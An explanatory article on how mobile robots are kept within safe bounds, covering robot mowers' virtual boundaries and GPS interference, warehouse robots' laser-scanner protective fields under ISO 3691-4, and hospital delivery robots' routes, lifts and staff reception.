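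A camera can also find the boundary by recognising where the grass ends. LiveNews.co.nz's *Lawnova Returns to spoga+gafa with Second-Generation Robotic Mower* (2026), a company press release, describes mowers that use AI to help identify the edge of the lawn and so reduce manual setup. The company is also working on commands in everyday language, such as to mow the back garden but avoid the flower beds.

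Using a camera to recognise grass works best where the lawn meets a path or a bed of soil. It cannot show where one garden ends if the neighbour's lawn begins without a fence. Fallen leaves may hide a real edge, and the mower may mistake a roadside verge for part of the lawn. The owner still has to check the boundary the mower finds, so the camera saves less work than intended.

### One machine length, one metre and five seconds

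Clause 22.104 of the European mower standard limits how far a mower may stray, whether its boundary is a wire or a pre-programmed area. In the 2021 amendment from CENELEC, the main rules are:

- **At the boundary:** a mower running automatically may cross the line by no more than its own length.
- **Outside the area:** if somebody puts the mower down outside its area, it may not operate more than 1 m from the boundary, unless a person is controlling it.
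- **Without a signal:** if the mower stops receiving a signal that it needs to recognise its area, it may travel at most 1 m or stay within 1 m of where it was. The blades must stop within 5 seconds.
- **After a change:** if the working area changes, the mower cannot run automatically until it has been through a restart procedure. This rule does not apply to wires.

A mower that loses its satellite corrections while travelling at 0.5 m/s reaches the 1 m limit in 2 seconds, and its blades may keep turning for another 3. If testers introduce a fault into its circuits, the limits may double to 2 m of travel and 10 seconds of blade rotation. In that case a person has to restart the blades by hand, and the mower may permit only one attempt.

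Under the allowance of one machine length, a mower 60 cm long could cross the line completely and stand on the pavement next to the lawn. If it loses its signal right at the edge, it should reach this limit before it has travelled the full metre. An owner who draws the line exactly along the edge of a pond therefore leaves no room for a permitted error. Husqvarna's manual tells owners not to lay working areas or transport paths across public footpaths.

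If the same 60 cm mower kept mowing on a float solution with an error of 1 m, which is more than its own length, it could break the rule even though all its receivers were working. RTKdata says that models differ in how they react to a float solution. A cautious design would stop the mower, or rely on another sensor until the fixed solution came back.

The rules apply only in automatic mode. Under the IEC's 2020 amendment, a mower that is setting up its area with its blades off is not in that mode, so it can explore a lawn before it has a boundary.

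### When the position is precise but wrong

The limits of 1 m and 5 seconds take effect only when a signal is lost, so they do not help if the mower receives strong signals but calculates the wrong position from them. The limit of one machine length still applies, because the clause makes no exception for the cause of an escape. But none of the checks the clause lists (inspection, measurement, practical tests, circuit faults and software review) specifically covers a false satellite signal.

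A mower's position can be wrong even without an attack. If a gardener moves the reference station 30 cm towards the road and the system keeps the station's old coordinates, the whole boundary also moves 30 cm towards the road. The mower still has a fixed solution and reports centimetre accuracy. Because of this shift, Roborock tells owners to map the lawn again after moving the station. A robot vacuum has a similar problem when someone carries it into another room.

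The mower can also calculate the wrong number of whole waves, especially near a wall that reflects the signals. An error of one wave changes the calculated distance to that satellite by 19 cm, and the mower may treat the result as fixed until it detects the mistake from more measurements.

Ecovacs' support page *Why does my GOAT leave the map boundaries* lists a moved charging station and a badly installed RTK system among the reasons its GOAT mowers leave the mapped area. According to the page, light rain or poor light can also cause positioning errors. The mower may also cross the boundary or enter a no-go zone by design, because it treats everything within 2 m of its dock as a free area so that it can get back to recharge. A no-go zone on the map might therefore not keep it out of a pond 1.5 m from the dock.

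A mower can also leave its area even when its position estimate is correct. Roborock's *My mower went out the boundary during mowing sessions* lists blocked signals as a cause, but also wet grass and uneven ground, where the wheels can slip and carry the mower over the line. Better positioning would detect the slide but not prevent it. In places without satellite coverage, Ecovacs does not rely on its virtual boundary and recommends a fence more than 20 cm high, advice it repeats in *Why does the RTK signal strength map on the app show large*.

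### Jamming and spoofing

Satellite signals are easy to disturb because they are weak when they reach the ground. A satellite transmits about 30 watts from a height of 20,000 km, and about 10⁻¹⁶ watts arrives, according to Smolík (2021) in *Experience with car GPS signal jammer from Slovakia*. Smolík's institute in Bratislava investigated complaints of poor RTK measurements near roads and suspected jammers in trucks, since Slovakia charges trucks by the kilometre and records the distance with GPS. A mower in a front garden could lose its position each time a truck with a jammer passed.

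Jamming drowns the satellite signal in noise, so a mower can usually detect it and stop. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one. *When GPS lies* (2026), a page on the Polish government's website, calls spoofing "the most insidious form of interference" because devices keep working normally on false data. It describes hire scooters that brake in permitted streets as if they had entered a restricted zone, but does not mention mowers.

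Robot mowers that lose satellite data or receive false data may stop, set off in an unexpected direction or fail to recognise their virtual boundaries, according to Artūras Kaminskas, who heads the supervision of radio spectrum and equipment at Lithuania's communications regulator (Lrytas, *GPS trikdžiai*, 2026). The regulator traces deliberate interference in the region to Russia's Kaliningrad exclave. It advises owners to watch a mower that behaves oddly, rule out a mechanical fault and pause mowing while the signal is unstable.

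*Bunt maszyn. Kosiarki uciekają z posiadłości. Rewolucja?* (2026), in the Vilnius Polish-language newspaper Kurier Wileński, relays an expert warning about mowers escaping but does not count escapes. It reports that the regulator carried out 131 investigations of radio interference in the first seven months of 2026. That figure covers all kinds of interference and does not show how many mowers were involved, if any.

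Crude spoofing may stop a mower more often than it sends it out of its marked area. One transmitter that imitates all the satellites gives every receiver in range the same false position, so a mower with its own reference station would calculate that it was at the station, however far it drove. This would immediately conflict with the distance measured at its wheels. A mower can likewise reject a satellite position that jumps 3 m while its wheels have covered 5 cm.

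Slow errors are harder to catch. If the calculated position drifts by 1 cm a second, the difference looks much like wheel slip, and after a minute the mower is 60 cm out. A lidar or camera that recognises fixed objects could expose the drift if the mower uses it to check the satellite position, and not only as a substitute when the signal is lost.

Natural disturbances can also degrade satellite positioning. During the solar storm of May 2024, a John Deere dealership told farmers that the accuracy of some GPS systems had been "extremely compromised", according to 404 Media's *Solar Storm Knocks Out Farmers' Tractor GPS Systems During Peak Planting Season*. Problems at a shared reference station could affect many machines at once. The National Land Survey of Finland has taken part in tests in Norway that directed interference at a station used for precise positioning.

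### How often mowers leave their area

Ecovacs and Roborock have support pages about robots leaving their marked areas, so manufacturers are familiar with the problem, but the pages give no rates. In a log on the Swedish blog Cornucopia, one owner reported that the positioning on a wire-free Husqvarna mower had worked excellently over 235 hours and 346 km on a complicated plot.

That plot is an easy test, because tall obstacles along nearly all its edges would have stopped most escapes. A mower also needs a very low failure rate to cover that distance safely. If this one met a boundary every 10 m, it turned back about 34,600 times, and a mistake in one turn out of 10,000 would have put it over the line three or four times.

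Independent tests do not fill this gap. Which?'s *Robot lawn mowers* covers 26 models and describes tests of how well they cut grass and cope with obstacles and slopes. Consumer Reports also rates safety, and gives top marks for it to every robotic mower it recommends, but it does not describe a test of how far the mowers stray over a boundary or how they respond to a false signal. A simple first test would be to move the reference station by 30 cm, cover its antenna or park the mower beside a wall, and then measure how far over the line the mower went.

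Recalls offer little evidence of how well these systems keep mowers inside their boundaries. Which?'s recall notice and *Husqvarna Recalls All Wheel Drive Robotic Lawnmowers Due to Fire Hazard*, from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, both concern fire. A mower that strays into the road but comes to no harm may never be recorded.

### Who sets the boundary and who can move it

A boundary line on a map is only data, so it is easier to alter than a buried wire, which is hard to change without digging. Several people besides the owner may be able to alter the line or the software that interprets it.

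| Boundary | Who sets it | How it can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual wall | Owner places the beacon | Battery runs flat, or somebody moves the beacon |
| No-go zone | Owner draws it in an app | Robot misjudges its position or starts a new map |
| Boundary wire | Owner or installer lays it | An animal or gardener shifts the wire |
| RTK map | Owner marks the edge in an app | Somebody moves the station, or gains access to the account or the mower |
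| Lawn edge found by camera | Mower's software, with the owner's approval | A software update changes what the mower recognises as lawn |

The standard's restart rule gives some protection when the working area changes. It works well when a family member edits the map remotely, because the mower cannot simply carry on with the new boundary. It is less clear whether the rule would protect against a moved reference station, because the saved area stays the same while its real position shifts. The rule also depends on software that an intruder may control.

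In May 2026, the security researcher Andreas Makris showed that this was a practical risk with Yarbo's robot mowers. Working from Germany, he took control of one in the United States and nearly ran over an editor from The Verge, according to the OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026). Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) reports that all the robots shared one built-in administrator password, and that access to one robot effectively gave access to the worldwide fleet. About 11,000 robots were exposed.

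These accounts describe direct control of the robots rather than changes to their maps. But somebody with full control of a mower's operating system could presumably also change its boundary and skip the restart procedure. TechSpot reports that Makris could restart a robot even while its owner was using the emergency shutdown. The European standard requires a mower's stop button to override every other control.

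INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a hidden means of remote access in Yarbo's firmware that users could not switch off and that survived a factory reset. According to TechSpot, if an owner removed it or changed the password, a later firmware update reversed the change.

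## Protective fields on warehouse robots and what they miss

Amazon's early warehouse robots, called drive units, worked in a fenced area that kept the robots in and people out. These low, wheeled robots slid under a set of shelves, lifted it and carried it to a worker at the edge of the area. Many newer warehouse robots share the aisles with people on foot. They rely on a protective field, an area around the robot monitored by a laser scanner. If the scanner detects anything in the field, the robot stops.

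### Closing the floor or sharing it

ISO 3691-4 is the type C standard for "driverless industrial trucks", which include automated carts and autonomous mobile robots. The current edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), defines a confined zone as an enclosed space intended to keep everybody out, and a restricted zone as one intended to keep out only unauthorised people. An operating zone is any defined area where a robot works, even if its boundary is shown only by floor markings or the navigation system.

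Robots in a confined zone can be simple and fast because the fence protects people. The weak point is any opening for the robots, since a person may also fit through it. *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a guide from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, includes access to and from the zone among the protective measures. If the robots have no sensors for people, the gate is the only protection for somebody who tries to step inside to pick up a fallen parcel.

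The 2020 edition of the standard requires a robot in a shared aisle to stop before its rigid parts or its load touch "a stationary person". The earlier European standard, EN 1525, required only a signal that would enable the brakes to stop the vehicle. According to TÜV Rheinland, the newer wording means that manufacturers have to assess the sensors and the brakes together. The American standards institute ANSI explains in its summary of the 2023 edition that the brakes must also engage automatically if the power fails or the robot loses control of its speed or steering.

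Person detection and brake control must both reach performance level d, a reliability grade from another standard, ISO 13849, that corresponds to between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million. A fleet of 500 robots that each run 6,000 hours a year could have up to three such failures a year in each function. Most would hurt nobody, because nobody would be in the way. However, the grade measures how rarely the equipment fails and is little guide to what it can detect when it works, so a scanner with no fault can still miss a foot that is below its beam.

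The standard also depends on the building. It defines a floor as a level, smooth, prepared surface, such as concrete or asphalt, and has an annex on preparing the operating zones. It does not cover the additional hazards of freezers, explosive atmospheres, public roads or places open to people without training. A robot that complies with it in a warehouse would therefore need a separate safety assessment before working in a shop open to customers, even on an identical floor.

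*Industrial trucks* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute DIN, lists a draft revision from June 2026 that was open for public comment until 9 September.

### The scanner and its stored fields

A safety laser scanner measures distance by timing pulses of infrared light, as a time-of-flight cliff sensor does. A rotating mirror sweeps the pulses in a flat plane, usually close to the floor.

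The scanner compares each distance with a stored outline, the edge of the protective field. By default, it has to detect an object inside the outline in two successive rotations, according to *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* (2021), a guide from the German sensor manufacturer SICK. It then switches off its output signals and the robot brakes. Because the robot stops when the signals are missing, a cut cable also stops it, much as a burnt-out LED in a cliff sensor stops a vacuum.

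Earlier automated vehicles had contact strips that worked like the bumper on a robot vacuum. A vehicle with a contact strip must drive slowly enough to stop without injuring the person it has touched. A scanner detects people ahead of the vehicle, so the vehicle can drive much faster. ISO calls such a device a "virtual bumper".

The scanner stores several protective fields because no single field suits every speed. A field long enough for an open aisle would make the robot stop for every shelf it approached, while one short enough for parking would give too little warning in the aisle. The controller selects the field that matches the robot's speed and direction, which it gets from encoders that measure how fast the wheels or motors are turning.

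*Field switching and Personnel detection*, a page from the mobile robot manufacturer MiR, describes protective fields that grow with speed, bend in the direction of a turn and become larger when the robot carries a load. The robot stops for anything wider than about 70 mm in the active field and stays stopped until the field has been clear for at least two seconds.

Many robots also have warning fields further out. A robot slows down when it detects somebody there, so it rarely has to brake to a stop.

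### How long the field has to be

The field must cover the distance that the robot travels before its brakes engage, the distance it travels while braking, and a supplement for measurement errors and similar effects:

L = v × t + v² / (2 × a) + Z

where v is the robot's speed, t is the reaction time of the scanner and controls, a is the braking deceleration and Z is the supplement. The table uses a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, a deceleration of 1.5 m/s² and a supplement of 0.1 m.

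| Speed | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Supplement | Field length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.06 m | 0.03 m | 0.10 m | 0.19 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.33 m | 0.10 m | 0.63 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.75 m | 0.10 m | 1.15 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.40 m | 1.33 m | 0.10 m | 1.83 m |

When a robot's speed rises fivefold, from 0.3 to 1.5 m/s, its braking distance rises 25-fold. At 0.3 m/s, the supplement makes up more than half of the protective field.

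The deceleration is the least certain of these numbers. According to SICK, it depends on the type of brakes, the load, the direction of travel and the state of the wheels, among other things. If a heavy load or worn wheels reduced the deceleration from 1.5 to 1.0 m/s², a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s would need a field of about 1.53 m. With the original 1.15 m field, the robot would still be moving at about 0.7 m/s when it reached the person.

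The reaction time depends partly on a setting called multiple sampling, the number of successive rotations in which the scanner must detect an object before it reacts. Dust, insects and welding sparks can trigger a scanner set to two rotations, so some users choose a higher number. If each rotation takes 40 milliseconds, raising the number from two to five adds 120 milliseconds, during which a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels another 18 cm.

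Kidman (2019), an engineer at SICK, includes this setting in *6 common mistakes when setting up safety laser scanners*. He advises users who change it to note the new response time and recalculate the distance. A user who skips this step still gets fewer unnecessary stops, but the robot looks safer than it is because it still stops for people who are far enough away.

### A short field at high speed

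The calculation protects people only if the controller selects the right field. If the robot is travelling at 1.5 m/s with the 0.19 m field still active, it covers that distance in about 0.13 seconds. This is less than its reaction time, so it hits a person in its path before its brakes begin to slow it.

For this reason, Kidman argues that the equipment that selects the field should normally be as reliable as the scanner. Mobile robots usually have two encoders so the controller can compare their readings. He warns that some designers instead use an ordinary industrial controller or a single limit switch, which lowers the whole system's reliability to level c or even level a, however good the scanner is.

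Two encoders can also be wrong at the same time. If the wheels lock and slide on a wet floor, both encoders may measure a low speed while the robot is still moving fast. A controller that relied on them alone would then shorten the field when the robot needed more distance to stop.

Switching fields also takes time. If it takes 0.1 seconds, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 15 cm before the new field is active. In a cautious design, the robot switches to the longer field before it accelerates and keeps that field until it has slowed down. Some scanners can monitor several fields at once, which avoids part of this delay.

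### Above, below and beside the scan plane

A standing adult's shins cross the scan plane, but the scanner may miss a worker leaning out from a rack at waist height, a raised forklift tine, or the top of a table whose legs stand outside the field. The robot may fit under a table but hit it with its load.

An overhanging load also changes where the field should begin. If a pallet sticks out 20 cm past the robot's front edge, a field calculated from that edge is 20 cm too short. ISO's definition of the robot's path includes the area swept by its load, so whoever sets up the field has to allow for the largest load the robot will carry.

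Feet are a problem because the scanner detects the leg above them. If a shoe reaches 18 cm in front of the shin and the robot stops 10 cm from the shin, the robot overlaps the front 8 cm of the shoe. A robot whose body sits close to the floor then hits or crushes the toes. SICK's *outdoorScan3 Core I/O* (2022), a scanner manual, therefore calls for an additional supplement for vehicles without enough ground clearance. MiR warns that its fields do not account for feet and that the robot may drive over them. MiR tells employers to explain the fields to staff and have them wear safety shoes, but a visitor in trainers remains unprotected.

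A person lying on the floor may be entirely below the scanner's detection plane. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, published tests in *3D detection zone* (2026) in which 43 school pupils aged 14 or over tried to crawl under an invisible detection zone. When the zone began 300 mm above the floor, 41 of them succeeded. At 250 mm, 30 of 41 succeeded, but at 200 mm only one did. The tests concerned access to stationary machines, but the beam of a scanner mounted 300 mm up on a moving robot could also pass over a person who had collapsed in an aisle.

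Lowering the scanner makes this less likely. But the scanner must then detect ankles, which are narrower than calves, and Kidman recommends that scanners below 300 mm be able to detect objects 50 mm wide instead of 70 mm. According to the SICK manual, 70 mm is sufficient on vehicles even at a low mounting height, because the scanner moves with the vehicle. Kidman's rule seems meant mainly for stationary machines, where a leg can stay between two beams. On a moving robot, the beams shift across the leg and get closer together at shorter range, though by then the robot has less distance to stop.

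A single scanner on the front leaves the sides and back uncovered, so designers often build two into the corners of the vehicle. Side coverage matters most in turns. When a robot 1 m long and 0.7 m wide pivots on the spot, its corners swing about 26 cm beyond where its sides were. A field designed for driving straight ahead may not cover someone standing right beside the robot.

A scanner also cannot detect people behind a rack. If somebody steps out half a metre in front of a robot moving at 1.5 m/s, the robot will still be moving at about 1.3 m/s when it reaches them. To stop in time with the figures used here, it would have to approach the corner at no more than about 0.8 m/s. Warehouse operators can slow robots near crossings or move the racks back, but they have to tailor either change to the building.

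### Docking with detection switched off

A robot that collects goods from a conveyor has to drive right up to it. An active protective field would detect the conveyor as an obstacle and stop the robot before it arrived, so the controller switches to a very small field or mutes the detection, meaning it temporarily ignores the signal.

TÜV Rheinland reproduces conditions under which a robot with more than 500 mm of clearance on both sides and in front may drive at its rated speed if its detection is active. If detection in its direction of travel is muted, it may go no faster than 0.3 m/s. The area also becomes an operating hazard zone, where a person can be exposed to a hazard, and needs floor markings or additional warnings.

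The clearance and low speed give people room and time to get out of the way. At 0.3 m/s, a robot takes more than 1.6 seconds to cover half a metre. This helps a worker who notices the robot, but is much less useful to one who has their back to it or a foot caught under a pallet. Slow movement also does little to limit crushing, since a robot built to move several hundred kilograms can press hard at any speed.

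### The supplement that users leave out

A scanner's distance measurements vary slightly from one pulse to the next. Near the edge of the field, the scanner may place a leg just outside when it is just inside. The outer strip of the field is therefore unreliable, and the user has to extend the field by a supplement so that this strip lies beyond the distance the robot needs to stop.

IFA, the research institute of the German accident insurers, investigated whether users do this with scanners on transport vehicles at fixed transfer stations and on industrial trucks in the narrow aisles of high-bay warehouses. DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015), a two-page summary, reports that users often ignored the manufacturers' instructions on supplements or poorly understood how scanners work. It gives no numbers, so it is unclear how many vehicles had fields that were too small, and the finding is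 more than a decade old.

Without the 10 cm supplement, the field for a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s would be 1.05 m long. If the scanner misjudged the distance by 10 cm and detected a person only at 0.95 m, the robot would hit them at about 0.55 m/s, more than a third of its original speed.

One reason a user might leave out the supplement is lack of space. An 80 cm wide robot needs a 1.2 m aisle if its field extends an extra 10 cm on each side and another 10 cm separates the field from the racks to prevent false alarms. In a warehouse with 1.1 m aisles, the robot may keep stopping for the racks. Shrinking the field stops these false alarms immediately, but nobody sees the danger until someone is in the way.

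Reflective surfaces can make the error larger. SICK calls for an additional 350 mm if a retroreflector, a surface that sends light straight back to its source, is within 6 m of the field. This would lengthen the 0.19 m field to 0.54 m. Reflective tape is common in warehouses, so someone who puts up a new reflective sign near an aisle may unknowingly make an existing field too short.

### People who keep walking

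The field length calculation includes the robot's speed but not the person's. In its examples, the SICK manual assumes that the person "recognizes the danger and stands still". The standard also refers to a stationary person, and TÜV Rheinland says it does not cover people who walk towards the robot or step sideways into its path.

For stationary machines, safety engineers assume instead that the person keeps walking while the machine stops. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning sensors around these machines, uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. If a person walked at that speed towards a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s, they would meet about 0.38 seconds after the person entered the robot's 1.15 m field, with the robot still moving at about 1.2 m/s. The field would have to be about 3.1 m long for the robot to stop before they met.

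A field of that length would make robots stop constantly in a busy aisle, and no field could protect somebody who stepped out right in front of the robot. The assumption that people stop is reasonable for trained staff who see and hear the robot coming, but weaker for somebody carrying a tall box, wearing ear protection or looking at a handheld scanner. Staff may also become less inclined to stop once they are used to robots stopping for them.

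### Detection in three dimensions

Stereo cameras and 3D laser scanners can monitor a volume instead of a plane, so they can detect a leaning worker or a table top. Rules for using them as safety devices are still incomplete. DGUV notes that the October 2025 German edition of ISO 13855 mentions 3D systems but does not specify how to position their detection zones.

To fill this gap, it adapts the standard's formula for a person walking straight towards a stationary robot arm:

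S = K × T + D + Z

where S is the required distance, K is the walking speed, T is the system's response time, D is how far a person can reach through the detection zone before the sensor responds and Z is the sum of the supplements. With a response time of 0.3 seconds, a sensor that detects objects 70 mm wide needs a distance of 1.45 m, because somebody could stretch a whole arm through before it reacts. One that detects objects 55 mm wide needs only 0.97 m, since it should respond once the upper arm enters the zone.

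The new edition also includes supplements for moving machines, including one for vehicles too low to clear a person's feet and one for brakes that weaken over time. SICK's manual already had the supplement for feet in 2022, but other manufacturers will find it harder to overlook in the general standard.

A 3D sensor may not detect feet. Its measurements vary, so a detection zone that reached the floor would register the floor as an obstacle. In DGUV's example, with the sensor mounted above a stationary robot, the zone has to end above the floor, and the gap should be no more than 200 mm, or 300 mm if a risk assessment allows it. A shoe is only about 10 cm high, so it can fit inside that gap. Cameras on a mobile robot are likely to have a similar difficulty.

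People also find it hard to judge where an invisible detection zone begins. IFA had 20 people assemble parts next to a virtual robot surrounded by either a spherical or a box-shaped zone. They entered the sphere less often than the box, which was larger and had corners. Adding a warning zone around the detection zone reduced these intrusions, but when there was only a marking on the floor, people seemed unable to picture where the box extended above it. Judging the boundary is even harder with a mobile robot, because the zone moves and changes size with the robot's speed.

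### What injury reports record

Since 2015, US employers covered by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) have had to report work injuries that lead to an amputation, the loss of an eye or a stay in hospital. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in these reports between 2015 and 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and led to 66 injuries, mostly severed fingers and broken bones in the head or torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and led to 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet.

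Blind spots near the floor could explain the leg and foot fractures, but a low robot will usually hit a person's legs whatever the reason it failed to stop, so the injuries alone do not show that a scanner missed a foot. The study recommends collision avoidance systems that detect individual limbs. It also recommends more structured and detailed accident descriptions, which would help distinguish a missed foot from a muted field or a weak brake.

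The reports also cannot show how risky mobile robots are compared with stationary ones, because they do not include the number of robots of each kind or the hours people spend near them. Less serious injuries, such as a bruised shin, do not have to be reported, so the total number of collisions is probably much higher than 23.

Deaths are rarer and mainly involve stationary machines. Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges* reports that Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), found 41 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of them, and many victims were struck during maintenance.

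NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* includes a case study of a warehouse worker who was fatally crushed by the forks of a laser-guided vehicle. The worker had been trying to remove a piece of debris when the vehicle started moving again. A person clearing a jam may stand between the forks or against the load, where a protective field may not reach. If the robot is designed to restart once its field is clear, a person who leaves the field by stepping closer to the robot can set it in motion. People who work on a robot therefore need a way to switch it off that does not depend on the scanner.

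### A can of bear repellent

On 5 December 2018, a can of bear repellent, a concentrated pepper spray, burst in an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey. Twenty-four workers went to hospital, one of them in critical condition, and medical staff treated about 30 more at the warehouse, according to Associated Press' *U.S. reviewing robot accident that injured Amazon workers* (2018). Most had trouble breathing or burning in their throat or eyes.

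*24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray* (Youn, 2018) reports that the official investigation found "an automated machine accidentally punctured" the 9-ounce can. Headlines blamed a robot, but this wording could describe a drive unit, a robotic arm or a conveyor. Amazon's statement, quoted by Fortune (2018), mentioned only a "damaged aerosol can".

Fox Business' *Amazon bear repellent accident this week wasn’t its first* cites reports of a similar incident in Haslet, Texas, in 2015, and of a can that ruptured at an Indiana warehouse earlier in 2018 without injuring anyone. An employee there said the packaging popped open when somebody picked it up.

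A protective field could not have prevented the injuries in Robbinsville, because the spray could injure workers who were not near the machine. It dispersed in a confined area on the third floor, according to *OSHA investigates Amazon warehouse bear spray accident that left worker critical* (2018). A fence designed to stop people would also have let the fumes through. Safer packaging or a separate storage area for pressurised cans would have addressed the hazard more directly.

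ISO 3691-4 does not cover the additional hazards of loads that can become dangerous by their nature. The standard's examples include molten metal and acids, which a warehouse operator can easily recognise, but an aerosol can in a box of camping equipment is much easier to miss. A robot that carries thousands of different products will handle some that become dangerous only if they break.

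## Fixed routes and narrow tasks in hospitals and hotels

A hospital delivery robot moves goods like a warehouse robot, but it shares its corridors with patients and visitors who know nothing about it. The Pittsburgh company Aethon makes a long-established model, the TUG. Aethon's patent *Robotic ordering and delivery apparatuses, systems and methods* (Zini, Allen and colleagues, 2011) describes it as a low tractor about 51 cm wide and 18 cm high. It pulls a cart of linen, meals, medicine or blood samples.

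The TUG only has to take a cart from one known place to another. It has no arms, so the staff or the building must fill the cart, open doors and operate lifts for it.

### One delivery, step by step

A delivery starts when someone fills the cart, selects a destination on a touch screen and presses "go". A sensor in the coupling weighs the cart and can warn the person loading it if it is too heavy. The TUG in the patent can haul 227 kg on the flat but only 113 kg across the one-inch gap at the entrance to a lift. The hardest point on the route therefore limits the load for the whole trip, so the TUG can take 150 kg to a ward on the same floor but not to one upstairs.

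If nobody loads the cart, the robot stays at its dock, but this time need not be wasted. According to VUMC News, the robots at Vanderbilt University Medical Center recharge for five minutes every hour, and staff can load the next shipment during that time.

Engineers plan the robot's route before it sets out. They convert the architect's drawings into a scaled map, check it against measurements taken at key places and draw the robot's paths on it. They can keep the robot to one side of a corridor and set a separate speed limit for each stretch.

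On the way, the TUG tracks its position much as a robot vacuum does, from its wheels and a stored map, and corrects it by measuring its distance from the walls. In one version, several sensors along its side also show whether it is driving parallel to the wall. If two sensors a distance s apart measure distances d₁ and d₂, the robot's heading is off by

θ = arctan((d₁ − d₂) / s)

With sensors 30 cm apart, a 1 cm difference between their readings means an error of 1.9 degrees. The method works only if the sensors can reach a wall and the wall is where the map shows it. Parked beds can hide the wall, and moving a partition makes the map wrong.

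Clutter slows the robot even when there is room to pass. In one of the patent's examples, its speed limit falls from 0.91 to 0.61 m/s when it detects an obstacle less than 7.6 m ahead. If there were always an obstacle within that range, a 100 m corridor would take 164 seconds instead of 109. Among several obstacles, the robot slows further so that it can take more measurements as it moves between them. If it gets stuck, it notifies a help desk, where an employee can look through its camera and steer it out.

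At an automatic door, the TUG sends a radio signal to a receiver that closes the same circuit as the push button on the wall, which people can still use. The robot can't open a door with an ordinary handle, so the hospital can put a small box inside the room to flash or make a noise when the robot arrives. If the room is empty, the goods stay in the corridor. Zini and colleagues suggest a pager or text message for people who are often away from their desks.

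A cart in a doorway could prevent a fire door from closing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *AGV and AMR System Design Manual* (2023) lists safety signs and connections to fire doors, smoke alarms and sprinklers among the components of a hospital robot system. In *Mobile robots in hospital design projects*, Aethon tells architects that most hospitals are designed before anyone considers robots, and that fixing this later costs more. Aethon sells the robots, but its advice is plausible because moving a wall on a drawing is much cheaper than moving one in a working hospital.

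At the destination, an employee takes out the goods and presses a green button on the cart. The robot then goes to the next place in its queue or back to its dock. It can't leave until someone has time to unload it, so a cart that nobody empties also delays the next ward in the queue.

### Who waits for the lift

Between floors, the robot needs a lift to itself. In the patent, a control box connected to the lift's electrical cabinet reserves one in five steps:

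1. The robot stops to one side of the lift doors, where a bed can still get past, and requests the lift over the hospital's wireless network.
2. The control box stops the lift from answering calls from the landings.
3. The lift completes the trips that people inside have already selected.
4. It stands idle for about 10 seconds, to confirm that it is empty.
5. The robot takes control, and nobody else can use the lift until it has finished.

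TRL-RMF's *Lift and Doors Integration* describes a similar robot mode for other machines. In this mode, the lift keeps its doors open after the trip until it receives a new command, and displays warn people that automatic transport is under way.

The company that maintains the lift installs the control box. Aethon's *ReadyElevator* (2026), a brochure for the current version, says that the box works with nearly every brand of lift and also receives fire signals, so that robots behave properly in an emergency. A hospital may connect only some of its lifts, and a robot without a connected lift can serve only one floor. At the new Midland Metropolitan University Hospital near Birmingham, England, robots can use seven of the 28 lifts, according to Elevator World's *Robots Integrate With Otis Elevators at MMUH in U.K* (2025).

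Reserving a lift for a robot makes people wait. Suppose a hospital has eight robots that each make ten lift trips a day, and each trip keeps people out of the lift for two minutes. The lifts would be closed to people for a total of 2 hours and 40 minutes a day.

The alternative is to make the robot wait for people. At Odense University Hospital in Denmark, two robots that carry blood samples may take over a lift only after it has been inactive for 15 seconds, as Tornbjerg Eriksen (2023), in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work*, reports. If people call the lift at random, the robot's average wait is

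W = (e^(T/g) − 1) × (g + S)

where T is the 15 seconds, g is the average time before somebody calls an idle lift, and S is the length of each ride. The wait starts when the lift first becomes free. With rides of 40 seconds:

| Average time before the next call | Robot's average wait |
|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 28 seconds |
| 10 seconds | about 3 minutes |
| 5 seconds | about 14 minutes |

A lift that works well for the robot at five in the morning can be almost useless to it at noon, although neither has changed. The Odense robots often waited a long time for the lift. Once inside, they parked in the middle, which left no room for a member of staff with a trolley.

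### The same robot on two kinds of ward

Staff on different wards may react very differently to the same inconvenience. For their ethnographic study *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) observed and talked to people at work in a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. They compared the medical units with the post-partum units, which care for women who have just given birth.

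Staff on the post-partum units made the robot part of their work and social life, but on the medical units it disrupted the work and staff resisted it. Mutlu and Forlizzi attribute the difference to the kind of patient on each unit, which affects how urgent the work is, how staff organise it and how they use the corridors. Staff on the medical units had little tolerance for interruptions and felt that the robot took more effort than it saved. It also kept breaking down in the busy, cluttered corridors.

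*A robot as a co-worker?*, Boinot's summary of the study, reports that emergencies were less common on the post-natal unit and staff had fewer things to do at once. A maintenance worker who did not have to transport patients was always there to load the linen. On a unit without such a worker, a nurse would have had to leave another task to load the linen.

The robot's behaviour made the resentment worse. Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post that quotes press coverage of the research, identifies the robot as a TUG and reports that some staff kicked it. One staff member complained that it lacked "the manners we teach our children" and kept going while she stood aside for patients. The TUG's standard behaviour suited the relaxed post-natal ward but came across as demanding on the busy cancer ward.

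The conditions the TUG needed to operate therefore included the ward's workflow. A survey of the corridors would have shown that the medical units were cluttered, but not that the nurses had no time to unload a cart.

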